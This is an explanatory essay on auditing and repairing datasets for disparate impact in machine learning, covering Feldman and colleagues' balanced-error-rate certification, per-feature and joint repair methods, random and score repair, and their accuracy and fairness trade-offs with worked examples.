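Feldman and colleagues conclude that no classifier on the data will have disparate impact if the BER is above the threshold. The theorem supports this only for classifiers that select group 0 at or above the assumed rate, r0. The auditor takes r0 from past decisions, but a future employer can set any selection rate.

Suppose that the best possible predictor of group membership has a BER of 0.48. At r0 = 0.3 the threshold is 0.4625, so the data pass. A recruiter then uses a rule that selects 1% of group 0 and 2% of group 1. The rule's BER as a predictor of group is (1 + 0.01 − 0.02)/2 = 0.495, which is consistent with the auditor's finding that no predictor has a BER below 0.48, but its impact ratio is 0.5.

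A minimum BER of 0.48 limits the difference between the selection rates to 1 − 2 × 0.48, or 4 percentage points. Four points matter little if a classifier selects a third of applicants, but a great deal if it selects one in a hundred:

| Share of group 0 selected (r0) | Threshold for certification | Lowest impact ratio that a minimum BER of 0.48 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4625 | 0.88 |
| 16% | 0.4800 | 0.80 |
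| 10% | 0.4875 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.4938 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.4988 | 0.20 |

The last column is r0 / (r0 + D), where D is the largest possible difference between the selection rates, here 0.04. Del Barrio and colleagues derived this bound and identified D as the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The bound guarantees a pass under the four-fifths rule only if r0 is at least four times D (or at least 80%, since r1 cannot exceed 1). McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) concluded more generally in *Provably Fair Representations* that the minimum BER gives an exact limit on the difference in selection rates for all classifiers but no limit on the ratio.

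Feldman and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. As r0 approaches zero, the threshold approaches 0.5 and the theorem becomes vacuous, because every dataset has a predictor with a BER of 0.5 or less. They warned that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which would lower r0. But if the company keeps hiring the same share of the other group, the discrimination becomes easier to detect. With r1 at 25%, lowering r0 from 20% to 5% reduces the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.2 and the BER from 0.475 to 0.40. Discrimination is hard to detect when both hiring rates are low, as they are for any job with a hundred applicants per opening.

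### Tests that match the ratio

Menon and Williamson removed the dependence on r0 by giving the two kinds of error different weights. For the four-fifths rule, the weighted error is

4/9 × (1 − r1) + 5/9 × r0

This score is at least 4/9 exactly when r0/r1 is at least 0.8, whatever the selection rates. A rule that selects nobody scores 4/9, so a dataset is safe if no rule scores lower. The rule that selects 1% of one group and 2% of the other scores 0.441, which is below 4/9 (0.444), so it correctly fails. But the margin is only about 0.003, which an auditor would have trouble detecting in a sample of ordinary size.

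Menon and Williamson repeated the certification experiment on the German credit data with this measure. They added varying amounts of noise to the training records to get predictors of different quality. The weighted error agreed with the impact ratio every time, because the two conditions are algebraically equivalent for each classifier. A certificate requires finding the rule with the lowest weighted error, and the experiment does not show whether training can do this. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the approach to several groups, but compares each group's rate with the rate for the whole population, not with the highest group's rate as the four-fifths rule does.

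McNamara and colleagues found the lowest impact ratio that a dataset allows. Let η be the largest share of group 1 among people who have the same combination of features. The lowest ratio is

[P(z = 1) / P(z = 0)] × (1 − η) / η

A classifier produces the lowest possible ratio of the other group's selection rate to group 1's by selecting only people with the combination of features most concentrated in group 1. If the groups are equally large, the ratio is sure to stay at 0.8 or above only if no combination has more than 5/9 of its people, or about 56%, in group 1. If one combination occurs only in group 1, a classifier can push the ratio to zero. Few real datasets could meet the 5/9 limit. With a dozen or more features, many people have a combination that nobody else in the sample shares, so the sample is not enough to estimate how common that combination is in each group.

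### Weak predictors

All of these tests depend on the best possible predictor or rule, but an auditor has only the predictor that training produced. Its BER may be higher than the minimum, and the procedure certifies a dataset when the BER is high. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a better classifier makes the procedure more sensitive, but the procedure does not check how good the predictor is.

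The support vector machine in their experiments was linear, so it could only add up weighted features. Suppose half the men have two qualifications and the other half have neither, while half the women have only the first and half have only the second. Together, the two features identify everyone's sex, so the minimum BER is 0. But each qualification is equally common among men and women. A linear support vector machine would give both features a weight of zero and have a BER of 0.5, and the auditor would certify the data. An employer who required both qualifications would select half the men and no women.

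McNamara and colleagues pointed out that a company could also have a perverse incentive to use a weak predictor, because it makes the data look fair. A weak predictor can make data look fair even when nobody intends it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained neural networks to process text while hiding demographic information about its author. During training, a second network tried to recover that information, and its accuracy fell to chance. A new classifier trained afterwards on the same processed text was substantially more accurate.

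*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids the search for the best predictor by simplifying the data. It uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same features. The best predictor then predicts, for each cell, the group that has the larger share of its members there. The method counts the people from each group in each cell, allows for sampling error, and calculates a limit on the difference in selection rates that holds with 95% confidence for every classifier trained on the simplified data.

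On a health dataset with age as the protected attribute, one classifier had a difference of 26.2 percentage points, and the certified limit was 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same simplified data, half for accuracy and half to be as unfair as possible. Some of those trained for accuracy had larger differences than the original classifier, so testing only one kind of model would have understated the risk. All 24 stayed below the limit. Simplifying the data lowered the best achievable accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points.

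But a limit of 39.1 points is too loose for the four-fifths rule, since it allows selection rates of 40% for one group and 79% for the other. When Jovanović and colleagues reused the health data for new predictions, the smallest limit they reported was 12 points. That guarantees an impact ratio of at least 0.8 only if a classifier selects at least 48% of the group with the lower rate.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the user choose both the maximum difference and the confidence level. Their program transforms the data, trains an adversary to predict the protected attribute, and tests the adversary on held-out records. If the result doesn't meet the chosen limit at that confidence level, the program reports that it found no solution. Testing on held-out records guards against limits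 that look too favorable because of overfitting. But the guarantee still assumes a near-optimal adversary, and it limits the difference rather than the ratio.

### Sampling error and new applicants

Feldman and colleagues note that uncertainty in the BER produces a range of possible impact ratios, but their procedure compares a single estimate with the threshold and has no significance test. In the Ricci data, the test set is a third of the 118 candidates, or about 39 people. If the predictor does no better than chance, the standard error of its BER is about 0.08, about twice the distance between the threshold of 0.4625 and 0.5, so the estimate could fall on either side of the threshold by luck.

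Later papers developed statistical methods for the simpler task of judging one classifier. *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a large-sample confidence interval for the impact ratio and a test of whether the ratio is below a chosen level. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) works with the logarithm of the ratio. Small groups remain a problem. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), one group had only 69 documents, and the ratio varied so much between training runs that the paper drew no conclusion from it and relied on differences in rates instead.

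A larger sample does not help if the applicants change. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no way of representing data can guarantee equal selection rates for every population, unless it allows only classifiers that treat everyone the same. Changing only the sizes of the groups would not affect their selection rates, which are calculated within each group, but changing which members of each group apply can. Suppose half the men and half the women in the audited data hold a certificate. An employer who requires it would have an impact ratio of 1 on those data. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply to that employer hold the certificate, the ratio is 0.67.

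## Repairing features so that groups look alike, 2015

If a dataset fails certification, Feldman and colleagues propose changing its features until it passes. Their method, repair, adjusts each feature separately so that it has the same distribution in every group. A classifier can still use a repaired feature to compare people, but the feature on its own no longer helps predict a person's group.

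Feldman and colleagues repaired three datasets and reached an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on each. On the Adult income data, this reduced predictive performance only slightly. On the German credit data, the classifier did no better than chance after full repair.

### Ranks and the target distribution

The repair takes one numerical feature at a time and replaces each person's value in three steps:

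1. Find the person's rank, which is the share of their own group with a lower value.
2. Look up the value at that rank in each group.
3. Give the person the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.

In symbols, let F_z(x) be the rank of the value x within group z, and let Q_z(u) be the value at rank u in that group. The target distribution A has the values

Q_A(u) = median of Q_0(u) and Q_1(u)

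and a member of group z with the value x receives Q_A(F_z(x)). People at the same rank now have the same value whatever their group, so the feature has the same distribution in both groups. Anyone who tries to predict the group from it will have a BER of 0.5.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. The women's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100. The men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. Taking the midpoint between the women's and men's scores at every rank gives a normal distribution with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

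| Position in own group | Percentile | Woman's score | Man's score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deviation below the mean | 16th | 450 | 350 | 400 |
| At the mean | 50th | 550 | 400 | 475 |
| One deviation above | 84th | 650 | 450 | 550 |
| Two deviations above | 98th | 750 | 500 | 625 |

The paper's caption places the scores of 750, 500 and 625 at the 95th percentile, but a score two standard deviations above the mean is near the 98th. The 95th percentiles are about 714 for women and 482 for men, and the repair changes both to about 598.

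Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 500. It would admit 69% of the women and 2% of the men using the original scores, but 37% of each using the repaired scores.

The repair keeps the order within each group, because a higher rank has a higher value in both groups and therefore a higher midpoint. Feldman and colleagues argue that this lets an employer still choose stronger applicants over weaker ones, but that is true only within a group. A woman with a score of 640 receives about 543, while a man with 500 receives 625, which reverses their order.

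The US Employment Service's within-group percentiles worked on the same principle, but repair converts the result back to the feature's original scale, so any classifier can use it. The groups used for ranking don't have to be the protected groups. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a Texas law under which the University of Texas admits the top 10% of every high school class. This policy ranks students within their school, and the school a student attends correlates with race.

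### Why the target is a median

Feldman and colleagues wanted to change the data as little as possible. They measure change by the earthmover distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of earth and asks how much earth one must move, and how far, to turn it into another pile. For a single numerical feature, the distance between distributions P and R is the average gap between their values at the same rank:

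d(P, R) = ∫ |Q_P(u) − Q_R(u)| du, for u from 0 to 1

At any one rank, the median of the groups' values is the number with the smallest total distance to them. If three groups have the values 60, 70 and 95, moving them all to the median of 70 changes them by a total of 35 points, while moving them to the average of 75 changes them by 40. Choosing the median at every rank therefore minimises the sum of the groups' distances from the target.

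The midpoint is a reasonable compromise, but with two groups, minimal movement alone does not justify it, because every target between the two values requires the same total movement. In the SAT example, the distributions are about 150 points apart. Moving both groups to the midpoint shifts each by about 75 points on average. Raising the men's scores to match the women's shifts only the men, by about 150 points, and lowering the women's scores to match the men's shifts only the women, by the same amount. All three repairs give an impact ratio of 1, but a cutoff of 500 admits 37% of both groups at the midpoint, 69% if the men's scores are raised and 2% if the women's are lowered.

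The sum also gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. If 90% of applicants were men, changing only the women's scores would move the fewest points per person.

### Unchanged labels

Feldman and colleagues' repair changes the features but keeps the original labels, so that a classifier can learn to predict the original outcomes. Kamiran and Calders' earlier relabelling changed only the labels.

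If the repaired features together reveal nothing about the group, a classifier must select both groups at the same rate, even when the labels favor one of them. But the classifier still learns from the labels which features to favor. If the labels come from managers who undervalued a skill, the classifier will give that skill too little weight and choose the wrong people within each group.

The repair does not change the labels, so a test of it has to examine a classifier's decisions. In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) measured the impact ratio in the labels before and after repair. It was 0.360 both times on the Adult data and 0.897 both times on the German credit data. The repair could not have changed these ratios, but Oldfield and colleagues took the result as a sign that it has limited effect by itself. The classifier results they print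 are for reweighing, not for the repair.

### Partial repair

Feldman and colleagues expected full repair to make classifiers less accurate, so they also defined two forms of partial repair, both with a setting λ that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair).

Geometric repair moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. The new value at rank u in group z is

(1 − λ) × Q_z(u) + λ × Q_A(u)

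At λ = 0.5, the woman with 750 receives 687.5 and the man with 500 receives 562.5, which halves the gap between them. Each group moves toward the target by λ times its earthmover distance from it, and the order within groups stays the same.

Combinatorial repair, unlike geometric repair, moves a value along an ordered list of existing values. In the formal definition, the list contains the values that the groups have at the person's rank, and a value at position ρ, measured from 0 to 1, moves to position (1 − λ)ρ + λ/2, rounded down. In the experiments, the program moved through all the valid values of the feature. For example, if these are 10, 12, 20, 40 and 50, and full repair would change a 10 to a 50, combinatorial repair at λ = 0.5 goes two of the four steps and gives 20. Geometric repair gives 30, a value that nobody in the data had.

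Combinatorial repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Feldman and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that predicting the group becomes steadily harder as λ rises.

Neither form lets a user choose an impact ratio directly. The geometric formula gives these results for the SAT example with a cutoff of 500:

| λ | Women admitted | Men admitted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
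| 0 | 69.1% | 2.3% | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 55.7% | 15.9% | 0.285 |
| 0.9 | 41.1% | 32.7% | 0.796 |
| 1 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 1.000 |

Even a repair of 90% narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. If the college raises its cutoff to 600, the same repair gives a ratio of about 0.52, because the remaining differences between the groups affect the ratio more near the top of the scale. A user therefore has to try several values of λ with the intended classifier and selection rate and check the ratio each time.

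### How Feldman and colleagues tested it

The experiments used the same three classifiers as the certification test and the same three datasets:

- **Ricci:** 118 firefighters, with their oral, written and combined scores on the New Haven promotion exams.
- **German credit:** 1,000 borrowers with 20 features each, labeled as good or bad credit risks. Kamiran and Calders had found that splitting them at age 25 gave the most discrimination.
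- **Adult:** 48,842 people, a larger version of the dataset than Zafar and colleagues used.

Feldman and colleagues made 20 altered versions of each dataset, ten by combinatorial repair and ten by geometric repair, with λ rising in steps of 0.1. They dropped the unordered features and the protected attributes, converted ordered categories to whole numbers, and scaled each feature to between 0 and 1.

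The groups differ in size, so their ranks do not line up person by person. The program sorts each group into as many buckets as the smaller group has members. With 200 younger and 800 older borrowers, each bucket holds one younger borrower or four older ones. The program takes the median value in each bucket and then the midpoint between the medians of the two groups' matching buckets. All four older borrowers in a bucket receive the same repaired value, so the larger group loses some detail.

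Feldman and colleagues trained the classifiers on records weighted so that favorable and unfavorable labels counted equally. They measured performance by utility, which is 1 − BER, where the BER is for predicting the label, not the group. Utility is therefore the average of the share of favorable labels predicted correctly and the share of unfavorable labels predicted correctly. A coin toss has a utility of 50%.

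### The loss of utility

All three datasets started with an impact ratio below 0.8, and some degree of repair raised each to 0.8 or above. The two forms of partial repair performed about equally well.

Full repair reduced the support vector machine's utility from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, and from about 72% to 50% on the German credit data. With about 333 people in the German test set, the standard error of the utility is around three percentage points, so chance cannot explain a drop of 22. A high impact ratio is not much of an achievement at 50% utility, since a classifier that ignores all the features and chooses borrowers at random also selects both groups at the same rate.

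Feldman and colleagues suspected that the difference between the two results was inherent in the datasets' labels, but did not test this. The German records are also a poor basis for general conclusions. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), they date from 1973 to 1975 and heavily over-represent bad credits, and the widely used version has severe errors in its coding information. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) also lists an incorrect code table as a flaw. Such errors could affect a repair that depends on knowing which categories are ordered.

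The small loss in accuracy on the Adult data may not carry over to other problems. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the dataset to a 1994 Census Bureau survey and rebuilt it with exact incomes, which let them move the $50,000 threshold for the favorable label. That threshold was at the 76th percentile of all incomes but the 89th percentile of women's, so few women in the data have the favorable label. Ding and colleagues tested three other methods of equalizing selection rates, including Zemel and colleagues' representations, and found that accuracy fell significantly more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

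The Ricci data have no independent measure of how good a firefighter each candidate was. Feldman and colleagues treated the original exam result as the correct answer, with a combined score of at least 70% counting as a pass, and applied the same cutoff to the repaired scores. Utility before repair is therefore 100% by definition, and every candidate whose result changes counts as an error. If repair gave both groups a pass rate of 45%, about 10 white candidates would lose a pass and seven or eight others would gain one. Those figures measure only how far the results changed, so they can't be used to judge whether the city would promote worse officers.

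In the other datasets too, if the labels are correct and one group has more favorable labels, equal selection rates require some errors. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, restate the known result that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their shares of favorable labels. Oldfield and colleagues put that difference at 19.5 percentage points for men and women in the full Adult data. Ordinary classifiers already make more errors than that. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was right for 85% of everyone and 92.7% of women, which implies about 81% of men, so its two error rates add up to roughly 26 points. On these data, the minimum does not by itself require any loss of overall accuracy.

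Even when selection rates are close, error rates may differ between the groups. Parikh and colleagues tested this with learned features, not Feldman and colleagues' repair. On the Adult data, they removed most of the information about the group, and the difference in selection rates fell from 40 percentage points to 4. But a measure of the difference in how the classifier treated people with the same label in the two groups rose from 0.28 to 0.40. This counts against equal selection rates if the labels are right, but if they record past discrimination, some of the apparent errors may correct for it.

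### Overshooting and joint repair

Some partially repaired versions had impact ratios above 1, meaning that the classifier selected a larger share of the initially disadvantaged group than of the majority. Feldman and colleagues considered this unfair to the majority. Under the symmetrical p-percent rule, a ratio of 1.2, for example, counts as 0.83 and still passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio can exceed 1 because a classifier adds up several features, and repairing each one separately does not control how they combine.

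Feldman and colleagues also repaired the Adult data by sex and race together, treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups. Utility stayed between about 71.5% and 73.5%, and the loss was close to the larger of the losses from repairing by sex or race alone. They attributed this partly to the size of the dataset, which left enough people in every group. Adding more attributes would soon produce small groups, and the size of the smallest group determines how many buckets the repair can use.

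The impact ratio in this test was an average over the other three groups, each compared with white men. An average can be above four-fifths even when one group's ratio is far below it. For example, ratios of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.6 average 0.85.

### Comparison with earlier methods

Feldman and colleagues compared their repair with Kamishima and colleagues' penalty, Zemel and colleagues' representations and a fair version of naive Bayes. They used published results from Zemel and colleagues and, like them, measured fairness by the difference in selection rates. They report that on both the Adult and German data, for any level of fairness, some combination of repair and classifier was more accurate than the competing methods.

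Feldman and colleagues had part of this advantage before any repair, because their logistic regression was already fairer and more accurate than the plain logistic regression in Zemel and colleagues' results. They suggest that weighting the two labels equally may explain the difference. Their method also had more chances to do well, since each earlier method had one chosen setting, while theirs had 63 combinations of three classifiers and 21 versions of the data, including the original. Picking the best of 63 results after seeing the test data makes a method look better than it would perform for a user who has to choose in advance.

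Three of the five researchers took part in a broader comparison, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues' *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2018). They tested every method on the same datasets, splitting each at random into training and test records ten times. No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on all the datasets. On the Adult data, changing λ in the repair traded accuracy against fairness as expected, but the impact ratio for sex stayed low even with methods designed to raise it. Friedler and colleagues attributed this to how strongly sex predicts income in the data. They also kept the unordered categories, turning them into yes-or-no columns, which may help explain why the result was worse than in 2015.

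After repair, a support vector machine was consistently more accurate when the data distinguished two racial groups rather than several. Friedler and colleagues speculate that ranking people within larger groups preserves more information.

Results varied so much between the ten divisions that Friedler and colleagues (2018) called fairness methods more brittle than people had thought. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this variation to classifiers with untuned settings. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reports low variation for most methods on the Adult data and similar results on its other datasets. The methods may therefore be less brittle than the 2018 results suggested, but Feldman and colleagues' original figures come from a single division of each dataset.

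Researchers still use the repair as a baseline. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested it alongside reweighing and Zemel and colleagues' representations on artificial records generated to protect people's privacy. Methods of this kind consistently reduced the differences between groups but lost some predictive performance.

### Unordered categories and tied values

A rank requires an order, so the 2015 repair cannot handle features such as occupation or marital status. Dropping them discards useful information.

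In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) extended the repair to categorical features while developing a way to measure how much a feature influences a classifier. The target share of each category is the median of the groups' shares. Suppose that 50% of women and 20% of men are clerks, 20% of women and 50% of men are mechanics, and 30% of each are in sales. The target is 35% clerks, 35% mechanics and 30% in sales, so the method relabels 15% of the women from clerk to mechanic and 15% of the men from mechanic to clerk. It tries to change as few records as possible, but it chooses arbitrarily which clerks become mechanics, so two women with identical records can end up with different occupations.

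Numerical features with many tied values have a similar problem. Suppose 60% of men and 30% of women have no work experience. A repair that gives the same new value to everyone in a group with zero years cannot give both groups the midpoint distribution. It must either leave a difference between the groups or assign different values to people whose records are the same.

Adler and colleagues also warn that a method that works on one feature at a time may not remove all information about the group, because a combination of features can reveal information that no single feature does.

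### Using repaired data

A repaired record no longer describes the person accurately. In an example from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), women in the Adult data generally work fewer hours per week than men, so the repair slightly raises the women's recorded hours and lowers the men's.

The repair also requires the protected attribute of everyone the classifier scores. A classifier trained on repaired data must be given repaired values, and a new applicant's rank depends on the applicant's group. An employer that does not collect this information cannot apply the method. Applying it means using group membership to alter each applicant's record, which may count as disparate treatment.

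The method ranks new applicants against earlier records. In the SAT example, suppose that the next year's male applicants average 425 instead of 400, while the women's scores stay the same. A man with 425 is half a standard deviation above the earlier men's mean, so he receives 512.5. With a cutoff of 500, the college would admit about 57% of the men and 37% of the women.

Finally, Feldman and colleagues assume that the employer acts in good faith. An employer that keeps the original features can train a classifier on them and ignore the repaired ones.

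## Repairing many features together, 2017 to 2026

Matching the groups on each feature separately does not necessarily match them on combinations of features. Suppose an employer uses two tests, each scored high or low. In group A, half the people score high on both tests and half score low on both. In group B, half score high only on the first test and half only on the second. Half of each group scores high on each test, so Feldman and colleagues' repair, which treats one feature at a time, changes nothing. But if the employer accepts only people with two high scores, it selects 50% of group A and nobody from group B.

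Less extreme differences can also break the four-fifths rule. Suppose both scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.8 in one group and 0 in the other. An employer who adds the scores and accepts totals above 2.5 selects 9.4% of the first group and 3.9% of the second, for an impact ratio of 0.41.

From 2017, statisticians developed repairs that match whole combinations of features. On the Adult income data, one such repair gave men and women equal selection rates. It barely reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, but it raised a random forest's error rate by almost four percentage points.

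### Adjusting features in sequence

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, adjust the features one after another, taking the earlier ones into account each time:

1. Rank each person on the first feature within their own group, and give them the value at that rank in the whole population.
2. Rank each person on the second feature among people of the same group who have the same adjusted first feature, and convert the rank in the same way.
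3. Continue through the list, comparing people who match on everything adjusted so far.

Each adjusted feature is then independent of the group and the earlier adjusted features taken together, so no combination reveals the group.

The method gives people who tie random ranks within the range they share. In the two-test example, everyone in group A with a high first score also has a high second score, so they all tie. Random ranks give half of them a high second score and half a low one, and the same happens in group B. The employer now selects 25% of each group, but the second score is random.

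Random ranks also solve the 2015 repair's problem with tied values, which arises when, for example, 60% of men and 30% of women have no work experience. If the groups are equally large, 45% of everyone has none, so the repair leaves 45% of each group at zero. Each man with no experience has a 75% chance of keeping his zero. Every woman with no experience keeps hers, and the next 15% of women, those with the least experience above zero, drop to zero.

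Johndrow and Lum tested the method on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, which journalists at ProPublica had collected to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-offending. They used age, sex, adult offenses and three counts of juvenile charges to predict re-arrest within two years. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted much higher risks for African Americans even though race was not among its features. After adjustment, the predicted risks had nearly the same distribution for every race.

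The area under the curve (AUC) fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested has a higher predicted risk than one who was not, so 0.5 is chance. Johndrow and Lum averaged predictions over 50 adjusted datasets to limit the effect of the random ranks. With a cutoff at a predicted risk of 50%, the errors changed as follows:

| | African American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
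|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk among those not re-arrested, before | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| The same, after adjustment | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Re-arrested among those flagged, before | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| The same, after adjustment | 75% | 63% | 65% |

False alarms became more evenly spread, but flagged African Americans were now more likely to be re-arrested than other flagged people. Johndrow and Lum accept this because they consider re-arrest a racially biased measure of re-offending. They argue that, without better evidence, one should assume the races are equally likely to re-offend, though it is not possible to test that assumption with the records.

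The method also depends on a good statistical model at every step. In the two-test example, a regression that predicts the second score from the group and the first score finds no relationship unless it includes a term for their combination. Without that term, the adjustment would change nothing. Johndrow and Lum checked their adjusted data by measuring the association between every pair of variables, but this check would not reveal the problem, because every pair in the example is independent when the groups are the same size. They acknowledge that the check covers only two-way relationships and advise against automating the models.

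### Optimal transport and the barycentre

Del Barrio and colleagues avoid such models by changing all of a person's features at once. They treat each person as a point whose coordinates are the features, and use optimal transport to match people in one group with people in the other so that the total squared distance between matched people is as small as possible. Both members of each pair are then moved to a point between them.

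The resulting points form the Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of the two distributions. Members of the larger group move less. If 90% of applicants are men, each woman moves nine tenths of the way toward her match and each man one tenth. For a single feature, the optimal matching pairs people by rank, so Feldman and colleagues' midpoint is the barycentre with equal weights.

In the two-test example, write 1 for a high score and 0 for a low one. One of the matchings that change the scores least overall pairs (1, 1) in group A with (1, 0) in group B, and (0, 0) in group A with (0, 1) in group B. If the groups are equally large, the repair moves each pair to its midpoint, (1, 0.5) or (0, 0.5). This leaves the first score unchanged and gives everyone the same second score, and any rule applied to the repaired scores selects both groups at the same rate.

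Del Barrio and colleagues also proved a limit on the loss of accuracy. Suppose that the probability of a favorable label changes by at most K for each unit of distance between people's features. Moving both groups to a common target then raises the lowest achievable error rate by at most

2√2 × K × √(π0 × W0² + π1 × W1²)

where π0 and π1 are the groups' shares of the population and W0² and W1² are the average squared distances that their members move. The barycentre makes this limit as small as possible. It is only an upper limit, however, so another target could turn out to cost less accuracy.

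In real samples the groups differ in size, and the program may match one woman's record to fractions of several men's records. If it averages those matches, she keeps a single record, but the two groups end up with slightly different distributions. If it splits her record into several weighted ones, one for each match, the distributions are identical.

Del Barrio and colleagues compared both versions with separate repair on five numerical features of the Adult data. They trained classifiers on the original records of 27,325 people and then repaired the records of 2,500 others:

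| Repair | Logistic regression: error | Impact ratio | Random forest: error | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 0.50 | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 21.3% | 0.94 | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Jointly, one record per person | 21.8% | 0.94 | 22.7% | 1.10 |
| Jointly, split records | 20.8% | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 |

The ratio is 1.00 by construction because both groups have the same repaired records. Separate repair also passed the four-fifths rule easily, so the weakness in the two-test example had little effect here. But these classifiers were trained to predict income, not to exploit combinations of features.

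About a quarter of people in the Adult data have the higher income, so predicting that nobody does would be wrong about 25% of the time. The random forest's accuracy advantage over that prediction fell by roughly half, from about 8 percentage points to about 4. Training the forest on repaired records might have reduced the loss.

### Random repair

Partial geometric repair can leave the groups as easy to tell apart as before, because it moves their scores closer together without necessarily making them overlap. Suppose everyone in one group scores 1 and everyone in the other scores 2. A 90% repair moves the scores to 1.45 and 1.55. The gap is a tenth of its original size, but a cutoff of 1.5 still separates the groups perfectly, so the balanced error rate (BER) for predicting the group is still 0.

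Del Barrio and colleagues therefore proposed random repair. With probability λ, the program replaces a person's record with the fully repaired version, and otherwise it leaves the record alone. A share λ of each group then has the same distribution, and any classifier selects those people at equal rates. Only the remaining 1 − λ can differ, so

r1 − r0 ≤ 1 − λ

BER ≥ 1/2 − (1 − λ)/2 = λ/2

At λ = 0.9, no predictor of the group can have a BER below 0.45. This limits the difference between the groups' selection rates, but not their ratio. In the example, 90% of each group now scores 1.5, and the rest keep their 1 or 2. An employer who accepts only people with a 2 selects 10% of one group and nobody from the other. The limit guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 only for classifiers that select at least 40% of the group with the lower rate.

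Random repair gives somewhat higher impact ratios than geometric repair in Feldman and colleagues' SAT example. With a cutoff of 500 and λ = 0.9, the ratio is 0.83 for random repair and 0.796 for geometric repair. With a cutoff of 600, both fail the four-fifths rule, at 0.58 and 0.52.

On the Adult data, del Barrio and colleagues looked for the smallest λ that brought the confidence interval for the impact ratio up to 0.8. Logistic regression needed λ = 0.3 with random repair, which gave an error rate of 20.7%, and λ = 0.55 with geometric repair, which gave 21.4%. The random forest needed λ = 0.5 with either method, and its error rate was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with geometric repair. At λ = 0.3 the theorem guarantees only that the BER is at least 0.15, so another classifier trained on the same data could still have a very low ratio.

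Random repair is also arbitrary, because two women with identical records can receive different decisions if the program happens to repair only one of the records.

### Repairing scores instead of features

A classifier reduces all of a person's features to one score, so repairing that score avoids having to repair combinations of features. In *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022) rank each person's score within their group and replace it with the average of the two groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. If no scores tie, both groups then have the same distribution of scores, and any cutoff selects the same share of each group.

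Partial repair moves each score a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues proved that the difference in selection rates, averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, then falls to 1 − λ times its original value. The difference at a particular cutoff can still be large. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in the first scores 0.4 while everyone in the second scores 0.6. A 90% repair changes these scores to 0.49 and 0.51. The average difference falls from 0.2 to 0.02, but a cutoff of 0.5 still selects all of the second group and none of the first.

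In their main experiments, they chose λ to equalise true positive rates (the share of people with a favorable label whom the classifier selects) rather than to meet the p-percent rule. With race as the protected attribute, the best λ was about 0.73, while equal selection rates require a λ of 1.

In the Adult data, score repair and Feldman and colleagues' feature repair both reduced the average difference in true positive rates between men and women from 0.065 to 0.014. Score repair lowered a support vector machine's AUC only from 0.884 to 0.882, while feature repair lowered it to 0.769. For race, in newer census data, the two methods had almost the same AUC, 0.816 and 0.81, but score repair left a smaller difference. Feature repair did better in one comparison, on a measure that combines false positives and false negatives for men and women.

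Score repair fixes only one classifier. Johndrow and Lum prefer to adjust the data because several organisations can then train their own models on the adjusted data. Score repair also closely resembles the within-group percentile scoring that Congress banned for employment tests in 1991.

### When partial repair is a good trade-off

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, worked out how much each degree of score repair reduces accuracy when the prediction is a number, such as a salary. They measured loss as the average squared difference from the best possible prediction, and unfairness as the average squared distance between the groups' predictions and the barycentre.

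With these measures, the loss from full repair equals the original unfairness. Moving each prediction a fraction λ of the way leaves (1 − λ)² of the unfairness and costs λ² of the full loss:

| λ | Unfairness left | Share of full repair's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 81% |

Chzhen and Schreuder proved that no other way of adjusting predictions improves accuracy or fairness without worsening the other. Removing the first half of the unfairness therefore reduces accuracy only a little, while removing the last few percent reduces it much more.

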